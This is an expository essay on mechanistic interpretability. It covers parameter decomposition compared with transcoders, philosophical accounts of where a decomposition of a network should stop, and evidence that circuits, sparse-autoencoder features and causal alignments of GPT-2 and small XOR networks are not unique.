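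A second example gives a reason to take the adversarial test seriously, even though one could call it unfair for creating combinations that never occur in normal use. In this example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >". Removing certain outputs of the layer 1 attention from the whole model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. When the researchers removed the same outputs from the circuit, with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1, as if the outputs did not matter. Under adversarial removal, it fell to 0.021. The adversarial test agreed with the ordinary ablation of the whole model, and the simple test was wrong.

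Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers often look for the smallest set of parts that preserves an answer. They may be right, although a circuit of attention heads is a different kind of object from a circuit of subcomponents. Even the circuit of 150 subcomponents is incomplete, since adversarial removal still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not try to explain all 150, so the circuit we can currently understand is the one that fails the test.

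The researchers also tried to change the model by editing a subcomponent in layer 2 that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed what it writes so that the model would predict "o", making a surprised face, and this worked with some side effects. For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change, on the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, so most edits would probably be harder. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, provides a little independent evidence. It got better results after training just the one subcomponent whose description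 mentioned only German.

### How it compares with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. With the usual training objectives, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active parts, however they counted the parts. But the comparison was uneven, because VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to copy the output of each MLP.

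When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The results now depended on whether the transcoders received the original model's activations ("clean" inputs) or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each replacement raised the model's loss.

| What replaces the MLPs | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
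|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but most did far worse under others. If a transcoder had learned only what its MLP does, its accuracy should not depend much on where its input came from. These transcoders seem to have also learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's stability is a better argument for it than its accuracy, because a description of how a part works should still hold when something else in the network changes.

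VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 10,000 because they counted use differently here.) In transcoders, the number of units in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed. The researchers also compared the directions that parts write, to see how often a part from a small decomposition had several close matches in a larger one. This happened for 57.0% of units in a transcoder with about 4,000 units, but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents.

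The second comparison is much weaker evidence than the steady number of subcomponents in use. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5. But when the researchers ran VPD from several random starting points, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. Many subcomponents probably have no close match, so few could have several.

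Nobody has yet shown that VPD works well on large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
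|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were no easier to interpret than random collections of text. In Goodfire's own version of this test, on the 67-million-parameter model, they did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. A similar filter did not fix VPD's poor results in the new tests. However, VPD's settings need careful tuning for each model, and a rival team may not have found the best ones.

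Cao and colleagues' own method pairs each rank-one piece of a weight matrix with a direction in the activations, so that the piece is active only when that direction is. The pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output, which is easier in a deep network. The researchers also note that a transcoder can be treated as a special case of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are closer than they seem. But their method does not require the pieces to add up to the weights, or the inactive ones to be removable in any combination. When they added those requirements, the effects were mixed or harmful. A piece can therefore have a clear trigger without being a faithful part of the computation, and the intruder test would not detect this.

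Editing the weights directly is a better check. When Cao and colleagues applied their method to all of GPT-2 small, they found pieces that matched several known roles in the indirect-object circuit. In head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, removing one query piece and one key piece largely suppressed the attention to the repeated name. But the division was not always fine enough to explain the circuit. One piece in head 5.5, an induction head, responded to tokens that follow *any* name, while the circuit has to distinguish the token that followed "John".

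## Where should the decomposition stop?

Researchers could keep dividing that piece of head 5.5 until they reached single weights, or they could have stopped earlier, at the whole head or the whole layer. Descriptions at all of these levels can be true of the same network, so researchers need a criterion besides truth to decide where to stop.

### Four true explanations of one neuron

Philosophers of biology have the same problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, gives four explanations of a nerve cell's ability to release chemical signals, called neurotransmitters, at one end if and only if such signals reach it at the other.

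Textbooks explain how a neuron passes on a signal in terms of molecules. Neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane, which open and let in sodium. The sodium changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens neighbouring channels, and the change spreads along the cell. At the far end it opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters makes small sacs of neurotransmitter merge with the membrane and release their contents.

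The other three explanations are also true, and each describes organised parts that change in a regular way, but something is wrong with each of them:

- **A causation error.** Suppose the binding also makes the membrane vibrate slightly, with no further effects. One could explain the release by saying that neurotransmitters arrive, the membrane vibrates, and then calcium enters at the far end. These events do follow one another, but the vibration doesn't cause the calcium to enter.
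- **A carving error.** One could cut the cell into four chunks of equal length and explain that each chunk changes the state of the next. The causes are real, but the chunks are arbitrary.
- **A zooming error.** One could describe the movements of all the atoms. One can also zoom too far out, by treating the whole cell as a black box.

The same errors are easy to make about a network. Explaining a refusal by citing a layer whose activity predicts it without causing it would be a causation error. Dividing GPT-2 small's twelve layers into four blocks of three, and explaining that each block changes the input of the next, would be a carving error. Listing every multiplication in the model would be a zooming error.

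Franklin-Hall agrees that the three odd explanations are bad, but she argues that theories of mechanistic explanation do not tell us why, and so have not got beyond the slogan "some explanations show how things work". Craver, for example, requires a genuine part to have stable properties, to exist under normal conditions, and to be something scientists can detect in several independent ways and manipulate to affect other things. A quarter of a neuron meets all of these requirements. Stability looks like the most promising requirement for ruling this out, but only the properties that matter for the signal need to be stable, and a quarter-neuron passes the signal on whenever the whole neuron does. Requiring the *most* stable parts would exclude too much. Proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, so biologists would have to replace them with the basic particles of physics.

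Quarter-neurons also pass Craver's mutual manipulability test, since damaging one changes what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what each quarter does. The later version of the test, which uses three experiments, would let them through for the same reason. In a network, copying the entire residual stream after layer 6 from a clean run into a corrupted one closes 100% of the gap between the runs, because everything later depends on that stream. The block of layers gets a perfect score, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the model works.

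### One level below

One popular rule is to explain an ability by the parts exactly one level below it, and then to explain those parts' abilities separately. Franklin-Hall calls this the *cascade view*. On this view, we should explain the heart's rhythm by the parts of the heart rather than by its atoms. Similarly, we should explain a model's copying by its heads, and only then explain the heads.

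The rule needs a definition of levels. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, propose that one thing is at a lower level than another if it is one of the other's working parts. Levels therefore exist only within a particular mechanism. Asking whether a hippocampus is at a higher level than a horse makes sense only if the hippocampus is that horse's own.

This also means that the *layers* of a network are not levels. Neuroscientists call some visual areas "higher" because they come later in processing, although the earlier areas are not parts of them. Likewise, an induction head in layer 5 is not at a higher level than the previous-token head in layer 4 whose output it uses, because both are parts of the same mechanism and neither contains the other.

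But Franklin-Hall points out that we cannot use this definition without already knowing which parts are genuine. Molecules are one level below the neuron unless quarter-neurons count as genuine parts, in which case quarter-neurons are one level below and molecules are two. She calls this the *levels problem*.

She also raises what she calls the *stop problem*. If opening the black box improves an explanation, it is unclear why opening the smaller boxes inside would not improve it further. A reductionist can argue that the best explanation is always at the lowest level, and that biologists stop earlier only because nobody could take in so much detail.

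The best reply is probably that most of the detail makes no difference. Povich and Craver give the example of a nerve impulse that causes a cell to release neurotransmitters. The arrangement of ions and channels matters only through its effect on the voltage. If the ions had been elsewhere but the voltage the same, the release would still have happened. An explanation of the release should therefore cite the impulse and leave out the position of each ion. Franklin-Hall considers this the most promising response to the stop problem, although she criticises it in another paper. Even if it fails as a general theory of explanation, researchers can apply it at each level by checking which lower-level changes would leave their claim true.

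### An induction head, level by level

Take an induction head in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each head works with 64 dimensions at a time, so its query, key, value and output matrices have 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights each, or 196,608 in total. (This leaves out a few constant terms.)

| Level | A question it answers | A change lower down that would leave the answer true |
|---|---|---|
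| The whole head | Why does the model continue "blue chair red blue" with "chair"? | The head finds "chair" by position instead of by matching tokens |
| The match and copy steps | How does the head find "chair" and pass it on? | Every query weight doubles and every key weight halves |
| The four matrices | What does the head read from the stream, and what does it write there? | A piece of one matrix that matters only for a few rare words disappears |
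| Rank-one pieces of the matrices | Which words depend on a particular piece? | Someone rounds each weight slightly |
| The 196,608 weights | What numbers does the head output? | The model moves to a different chip |

The second row is the easiest to check. Doubling every query weight and halving every key weight, with the constant terms scaled the same way, changes 98,304 weights, half of those in the head, but leaves every match score the same. Flipping the sign of every key weight changes only half as many weights, but it reverses the scores, so the head now attends least to the tokens it used to attend to most. A list of the weights contains all the information needed to work this out, but doesn't show that the scores depend only on the combination of query and key.

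Each level also leaves some questions open. Someone who knows only that the head copies what followed the earlier "blue" cannot say how it finds the place. Someone who also knows about the match and copy steps still has to look at the matrices to find out which words the head copies badly.

A decomposition could continue below the weights to the transistors of the chip. Interpretability researchers don't go that far, because a chip multiplies two numbers the same way whichever model it runs.

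### A complete trace

Biologists could not write out an atom-by-atom explanation of a neuron, but interpretability researchers can easily produce the equivalent for a neural network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that one can always record every step of a network's computation on a given input, and that this record is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and consider it rarely a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

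A trace of every arithmetic step in GPT-2 small would contain more than 100 million multiplications per token. For the text "blue chair red blue", the trace would include everything that led the model to predict "chair", but it wouldn't show which steps mattered. The text "green lamp red green" would require a second trace with mostly different numbers, even though an induction head does the same thing in both cases.

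As a reductionist could point out, anyone with the weights can run the model on the second text, or on any other, but this only gives us the model's answer again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we want to explain how a network *generalises*, or handles new inputs by using regularities it has learned. The match and copy steps explain why the two texts get the same treatment. The trace is a good test of the idea that more detail always gives a better explanation, because we have all the detail and networks are still hard to understand.

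### Where a field treats its parts as basic

In practice, scientists often stop decomposing where others in their field stop. Machamer, Darden and Craver called this *bottoming out* in a 2000 paper. Explanations end with parts that a field regards as "relatively fundamental", or that cause no difficulty for the purpose at hand. Molecular biologists and many neurobiologists stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and at activities such as pushing, bonding and diffusing. They rarely use quantum mechanics to explain a chemical bond.

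The stopping point varies between researchers and changes over time. A neurobiologist interested in behaviour may stop at a much higher level than one who studies the molecules in nerve cells. One early explanation of how amino acids line up to form a protein relied mainly on shapes that fit together. Biologists later replaced it with one based on weak chemical bonds.

This seems right as a description of science, but Franklin-Hall denies that it solves the problem. She compares it to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as a species. The taxonomists may well be right, but the definition does not explain what makes something a species.

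Interpretability researchers have a further reason not to rely on it, because their field has not settled on its basic parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, note that early work often treated neurons as the units of analysis, while newer methods look for units that cross architectural boundaries. Biologists came to rely on large molecules after decades of experiments. Interpretability researchers started with neurons because the architecture supplied them, and later found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

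A part that researchers already accept can also need further explanation. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the familiar label "induction head" made it easy to stop one step too early, before anyone had explained how those heads supply a position.

### Simpler, different and organised

Cummins suggests that an analysis is worth having to the extent that the parts' abilities are less sophisticated than the ability they explain, that they differ in kind from it, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. These conditions go together, because the simpler the parts are, the more their organisation has to contribute.

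His example of a poor analysis explains the general noise of the circulatory system as the sum of the sounds its parts make, with the heart responsible for the throb. The analysis is true, but it only explains a noise by smaller noises. Explaining a machine's ability to solve logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros is far more interesting, because no part does anything like solving a problem.

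These conditions, which Franklin-Hall does not discuss, deal with carving errors better than the tests she does discuss. A quarter of a neuron passes a signal along, much as the whole neuron does, and the four quarters are simply arranged in a row. A block of three layers has the same weakness, since it takes in a residual stream and passes on an updated one, as the whole model does.

Unfortunately, the conditions seem to encourage zooming errors. If we compared only the whole with its smallest parts, a decomposition into 196,608 weights would meet the conditions extremely well. Multiplying two numbers is far simpler than continuing a sequence and quite different from it, and the arrangement of the weights is very complex.

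The conditions work better when applied to one division at a time. Dividing the head into a match step and a copy step satisfies them well, because neither step continues a sequence alone and the copying depends on the match. Dividing a matrix into rank-one pieces satisfies them much less well, because each piece does a simpler version of what the matrix does, and the matrix's output is the sum of the pieces' outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls such a whole an *aggregate* rather than a mechanism. Craver's glass of gin is another aggregate.

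Rank-one pieces can still be worth finding if they interact with pieces of other matrices. In Goodfire's small language model, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together produced the attention to recent tokens in several heads. A researcher who stopped after decomposing one matrix would have missed this interaction.

Cummins also says that analysis should ideally end when general laws can explain what is left. Biologists divide an organism's abilities into simpler ones until they reach that point. For example, density and Archimedes' principle explain why an object rises in water, so we don't need to take the object apart.

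The corresponding laws for a network are the rules of arithmetic. They explain why multiplying a vector by a matrix gives the result it does, but not why this matrix makes a token match an earlier copy of itself. That depends on this network's weights, so the analysis has to continue until the facts left to explain would hold for any network.

### The shortest adequate description

A system divided too little has complicated parts, while one divided too much needs a long list of connections. This suggests stopping at the division that gives the shortest total description of the parts and their connections. Statisticians use a similar idea, called *minimum description length*, to choose between theories. They add the length of the theory to the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from it, and prefer the theory with the smallest total.

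Gauderis and colleagues apply this to neural networks. They draw a network as a diagram of boxes, which are its parts, joined by wires. The length of the description, in bits, is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{diagram}} + \sum_{\text{parts}} L_{\text{part}}$$

where $L_{\text{diagram}}$ is the cost of listing the boxes and wires and $L_{\text{part}}$ is the cost of specifying what one box computes. A *compressive refinement* redraws the diagram with different parts, so that it still computes the same thing within a chosen tolerance and the total does not increase. Dividing a part is worthwhile as long as the simpler pieces save more bits than the extra boxes and wires cost.

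The paper's worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16. The last two rows of the table apply the same bit counts to two cases that are not in the paper.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
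| A shared box that feeds an animal box and a colour box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, without the wire from the shared box to the colour box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| The same, with the two animal boxes merged into one | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |
| The third description, with a separate box for every weight | at least 200 | 200 | at least 4,800 |

The second description includes a wire that carries animal information to the colour box, which doesn't need it. This wrongly suggests that the network uses animal information to judge colour. Removing the wire saves 16 bits for the wire itself and 64 bits for its eight weights, and leaves two separate mechanisms that are easier to understand. Giving every weight its own box more than doubles the total number of bits. So the rule avoids both kinds of zooming error here, which none of the earlier rules did.

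In the fourth row, one matrix can replace the two consecutive animal boxes because the classifier is linear. This gives the shortest description in the table, but it omits an intermediate step that the network takes. Requiring the new description to match the network part by part would rule this out. However, as Gauderis and colleagues explain, methods with that requirement cannot find a mechanism that spans several of the original parts. Transcoders that copy one MLP at a time have this limitation. If only the final output has to match, researchers can find such mechanisms, but the new parts may not correspond to anything in particular in the original network.

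Under this rule, splitting the induction head's key matrix into rank-one pieces gives a shorter description only if 59 or fewer pieces are enough. Each piece consists of one direction with 768 entries and another with 64, so it takes 832 numbers to write down. A full set of 64 pieces takes 53,248 numbers, more than the 49,152 in the matrix itself. One could instead minimise the length of the description needed for each input, as Braun and colleagues do. A long list of pieces can then be worth having if each input needs only a few of them. So we have to decide what the description is for before we can find the shortest one.

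A short description may also be hard to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, compressing a file into a zip archive does not obviously help anyone understand it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also count the bits needed to relate the parts to ideas that people already have. Under their *parsimony criterion*, a refinement improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to this second count.

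Nobody knows how to measure how hard a description is to understand, which varies from person to person. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives the shortest lengths to the kinds of description we expect to find easiest, such as those with few active parts. If the code ranked descriptions by difficulty exactly as people would, a shorter description would always be at least as easy to understand. But this follows from how the code was chosen, so it isn't evidence that we chose well. The paper offers a framework and this one small calculation, and does not try to find a stopping point in a trained language model.

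### Stopping when the account serves its purpose

Compressive refinement depends on a tolerance that someone has to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the choice should depend on one's goal. A rough account may be enough to monitor a model or steer its behaviour, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. For instance, the account of head 10.7 as a copy suppressor scored well on some measures and poorly on others, so whether it is precise enough depends on which measures one cares about.

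Where to stop depends on our purpose, but the choice is not arbitrary, because we can test on the network whether an account is good enough for that purpose. Knowing that a model has an induction head may be enough to predict how it will continue a simple repetition. But Goodfire's researchers had to find a single piece of a matrix to change how a model completes emoticons without affecting much else.

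Researchers most often discover that they stopped too early when a claim fails on unusual inputs. In "blue chair green blue lamp red blue", there are two earlier "blue"s, so we can't tell whether to expect "chair" or "lamp" from the claim that the head copies whatever followed the earlier "blue". We have to go down to the match step. With the invented scores used earlier, where a match scores 4 and everything else 0, "chair" and "lamp" would each get about 48% of the attention.

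Saanum found that real induction heads do not always treat the successors equally. The match step as described so far cannot explain why a head would favour the first successor or the last, since both match equally well. A researcher would have to examine what else the query and key matrices read from the stream, such as the position of each candidate or the tokens before it. The original claim remains a good summary for texts with one earlier match.

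The toy model with five features in two dimensions is a similar case. The angles between the five directions explain why it mistakes features 1 and 3 for feature 2, which its role would not lead us to expect.

These examples suggest going down a level where a claim fails, and only as far as needed to explain the failure. Machamer and colleagues observe that biologists rarely meet an anomaly that forces them below their usual stopping point, although some problem might require it. Interpretability researchers seem to meet such anomalies much more often. Someone who needs a guarantee cannot wait for a claim to fail, and has to look for failures in advance, at finer levels and on untried inputs, without knowing which of the finer parts will matter.

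## Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Researchers who stop at the same level of detail may still divide a network into different parts. Many hope that better methods will end the disagreement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses how best to carve a network "at its joints", which means dividing it along lines set by its own structure. There is good reason to expect such lines, because networks handle inputs that were not in their training data, and something about their structure must explain this. Unlike an arbitrary division, one that followed this structure would help researchers predict what the network does on new inputs. But the paper says that decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations and have not yet produced a standard set of parts.

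*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition, a position philosophers call *explanatory pluralism*. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level. Similarly, the best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Pluralism implies that we should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Feature splitting therefore need not be a defect, since researchers may want coarse units for one task and fine ones for another.

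Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, support part of this with the example of a grandfather clock. One could divide it into left and right halves, metal and wooden parts, or large and small ones. We think of the gears and weights as its natural parts because we know it tells the time. Someone who used it as a doorstop would care about different properties.

People who believe that networks have natural joints can accept all this, because Cummins defines a function relative to an ability, so different abilities may call for different parts. It would be more worrying if two explanations of the *same* ability, at the same level, passed the same tests and still disagreed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call such explanations incompatible. They use *identifiable*, a term from statistics, for cases where only one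 explanation can pass the tests.

### Two circuits with few connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations of how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. They treated the model as a set of about 32,500 *edges*, each carrying the output of one component to a later component. A circuit is a subset of these edges. To test a circuit, they set the values on all other edges to zero and checked whether the model still scored the right name above the wrong one.

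A search procedure learns which edges to keep by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The fidelity term penalises circuits that fail the task, and the sparsity term penalises large ones. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. The last term, which is new, applies after the search has found one circuit. It penalises reusing any of that circuit's edges, which pushes the next search towards different ones.

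| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with all other edges at zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so both circuits are excellent by the usual standards. But they share only 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 edges that are in at least one of them. On eight other tasks, the researchers found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

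Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the sentences about Mary and John. The resulting circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 of these appeared in all 20 circuits. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

A comparison with chance suggests a different reading, in which the circuits share something like a core, surrounded by many edges that vary. A and B share 96 edges, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share. Twenty random sets would together cover about 14,300 edges, almost twice as many as the real circuits did, and would almost never have even one edge common to all 20. Yet 11 edges appeared in all 20 real circuits, although the search procedure penalised their reuse, and those 11 alone score above 90%.

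Other search methods are unstable too. One removes edges one at a time, and its result depends on the order in which it visits the heads within a layer, even though that order is arbitrary. Another gives different circuits when researchers change only the names in the prompts. A circuit published after a single run of such a method is probably one of many that would have passed.

### Does a circuit that works alone show how the model works?

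Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over when others are missing. The table above gives a reason to doubt this. If circuit A were a complete mechanism at work in the intact model, the model should still perform the task without B. But removing B's edges lowers accuracy to 45.8%, even though 1,062 of A's 1,158 edges and most of the rest of the model remain. Removing A's edges has much the same effect, although 1,193 of B's edges remain.

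Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential. Or perhaps A can do the task only when the rest of the model is switched off, and other edges interfere once B's are removed. Either way, the experiment shows that A or B alone is a poor account of what the whole model depends on. It does not show that two independent mechanisms work side by side.

The problem is clearer in an even smaller circuit, a chain of three edges that Chen and colleagues extracted from the 11 shared ones. These edges carry the input to the first MLP, that MLP's output to the values of head 10.7, and the head's output to the logits. With everything else set to zero, the model picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

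Head 10.7 is the copy suppressor, which in the intact model attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right name. It probably succeeds here because nothing reaches its queries and keys, so it must attend about equally to every word so far. "John" occurs twice in our usual sentence and "Mary" once. Since the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, the logit of "John" falls about twice as far, and "Mary" comes out ahead. The three edges can do the task, but they use the head in a way that the intact model does not.

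The researchers also removed these edges from the otherwise complete model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so none is necessary on its own. Removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. That drop is puzzling, because cutting a chain in one place already stops whatever passes along it. Without an explanation for the drop, it is hard to infer from these figures what the edges normally do.

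When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It found one only after they split the task in two, with sentences like "Mary and John … John gave" in one half and "John and Mary … John gave" in the other. They take this as evidence that the model does not need the three edges. But the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always in the same position within each half. A circuit can pick the first name, or the second, without detecting which name occurs twice.

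Chen and colleagues also use a counting argument to prove, under mild assumptions, that different circuits with nearly the same output must exist. Suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, but only 10,001 possible totals when rounded to the nearest thousandth, which means that many choices must share the same rounded total. A real model has far more subsets of edges, and its answer stays right as long as the total is high enough.

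The proof weakens the usual argument for a circuit, because finding a small set of edges that does the task is much less impressive if many such sets are bound to exist. It also weakens the argument that the model has many mechanisms. The alternative sets exist because there are so many subsets of edges, and most of them may have no more to do with how the model works than the quarters of a neuron do.

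### 45,543 interpretations of one small network

Large models have too many possible circuits for anyone to list them all. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed the circuits and checked each against the standard criteria.

They found 85 circuits, each of which computes XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

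One neuron can have several labels. Suppose that a neuron adds its two inputs. To treat it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which its activity counts as 1, and the label can depend on that choice.

| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 | Label with a cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
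| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gate** | | **OR** | **AND** |

Both labels fit the neuron perfectly but leave something out. "Adds its inputs" describes it better than either gate, so the conflict comes partly from forcing a quantity with three values into two. Some of the variety among the 85 circuits is probably harmless too, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra connection.

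Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Using interchange interventions, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So the test could not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve this either, and it would be odd to reject a very different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

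These networks had only two inputs and one trivial task, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. But they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### No standard list of features

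Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would avoid such problems by discovering a model's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test for completeness, they took two autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, one with 768 units and the other with 1,536. They added units from the larger one to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A fall in error meant that the unit had supplied missing information, whereas a unit that only duplicated information tended to raise the error. The 657 units whose directions were unlike any in the smaller autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure", usually lowered the error. So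 the smaller autoencoder had missed some things altogether, as well as describing others more coarsely.

To test whether units could be divided further, the researchers trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions found by a large autoencoder from about four of 2,304 smaller units. The direction for Albert Einstein divided into units for science, famous people, German things and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of such smaller units, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the original unit from five options 73% of the time.

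However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the other 45%, so the result is stronger evidence that the units contain recognisable ingredients than that they contain nothing else. The results also come from only one method, applied to two language models. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task. VPD does not give a unique list either, since separate runs often find different subcomponents.

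### When the map does all the work

Interchange interventions seem to be a stronger basis for uniqueness, because an algorithm has to predict what happens after every swap. But researchers first have to match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activity. They usually do this by learning an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. The map's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

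Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input.
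- At each layer, some pattern of activations would produce any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A swap usually creates a mixture of coordinates that no real input would produce, and nothing in the network's normal behaviour determines which activations that mixture should correspond to. Since the activations preserve the inputs, a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's output and convert the mixture into activations that produce it. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network only produces the output.

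Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can learn such maps. Their algorithm for the indirect-object task had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complex map, the algorithm matched Pythia models almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The score of a linear map rose as the model learned the task, as we would want from a measure of how the model works. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and they would miss any information that a network does not encode linearly.

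Philosophers met this problem in trying to say when a physical system carries out a computation. On some early accounts, it does so if its states can be matched to the computation's so that each leads to the right next state. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in the matching, almost any system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this answer but point out that one still has to decide which mappings between system and computation to allow.

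One of their examples shows why even a perfect match can leave it unclear what the parts are. Suppose a circuit takes four symbols as input and outputs whether comparing the first two gives the same result as comparing the last two.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First stored value | whether the first pair match | whether the first pair match |
| Second stored value | whether the last pair match | the final answer |
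| Last step | compare the two stored values | copy the second stored value |

The stored values in each version determine those in the other. The versions differ in what counts as a single change, since changing only the first value in version 1 means changing both values in version 2. If a map may mix values freely, experiments on the system cannot favour one version, because any experiment described in one can also be described in the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where a network represents each variable. One remedy is to require a separate block of the network for each variable, but researchers then need a reason to choose one set of blocks over another.

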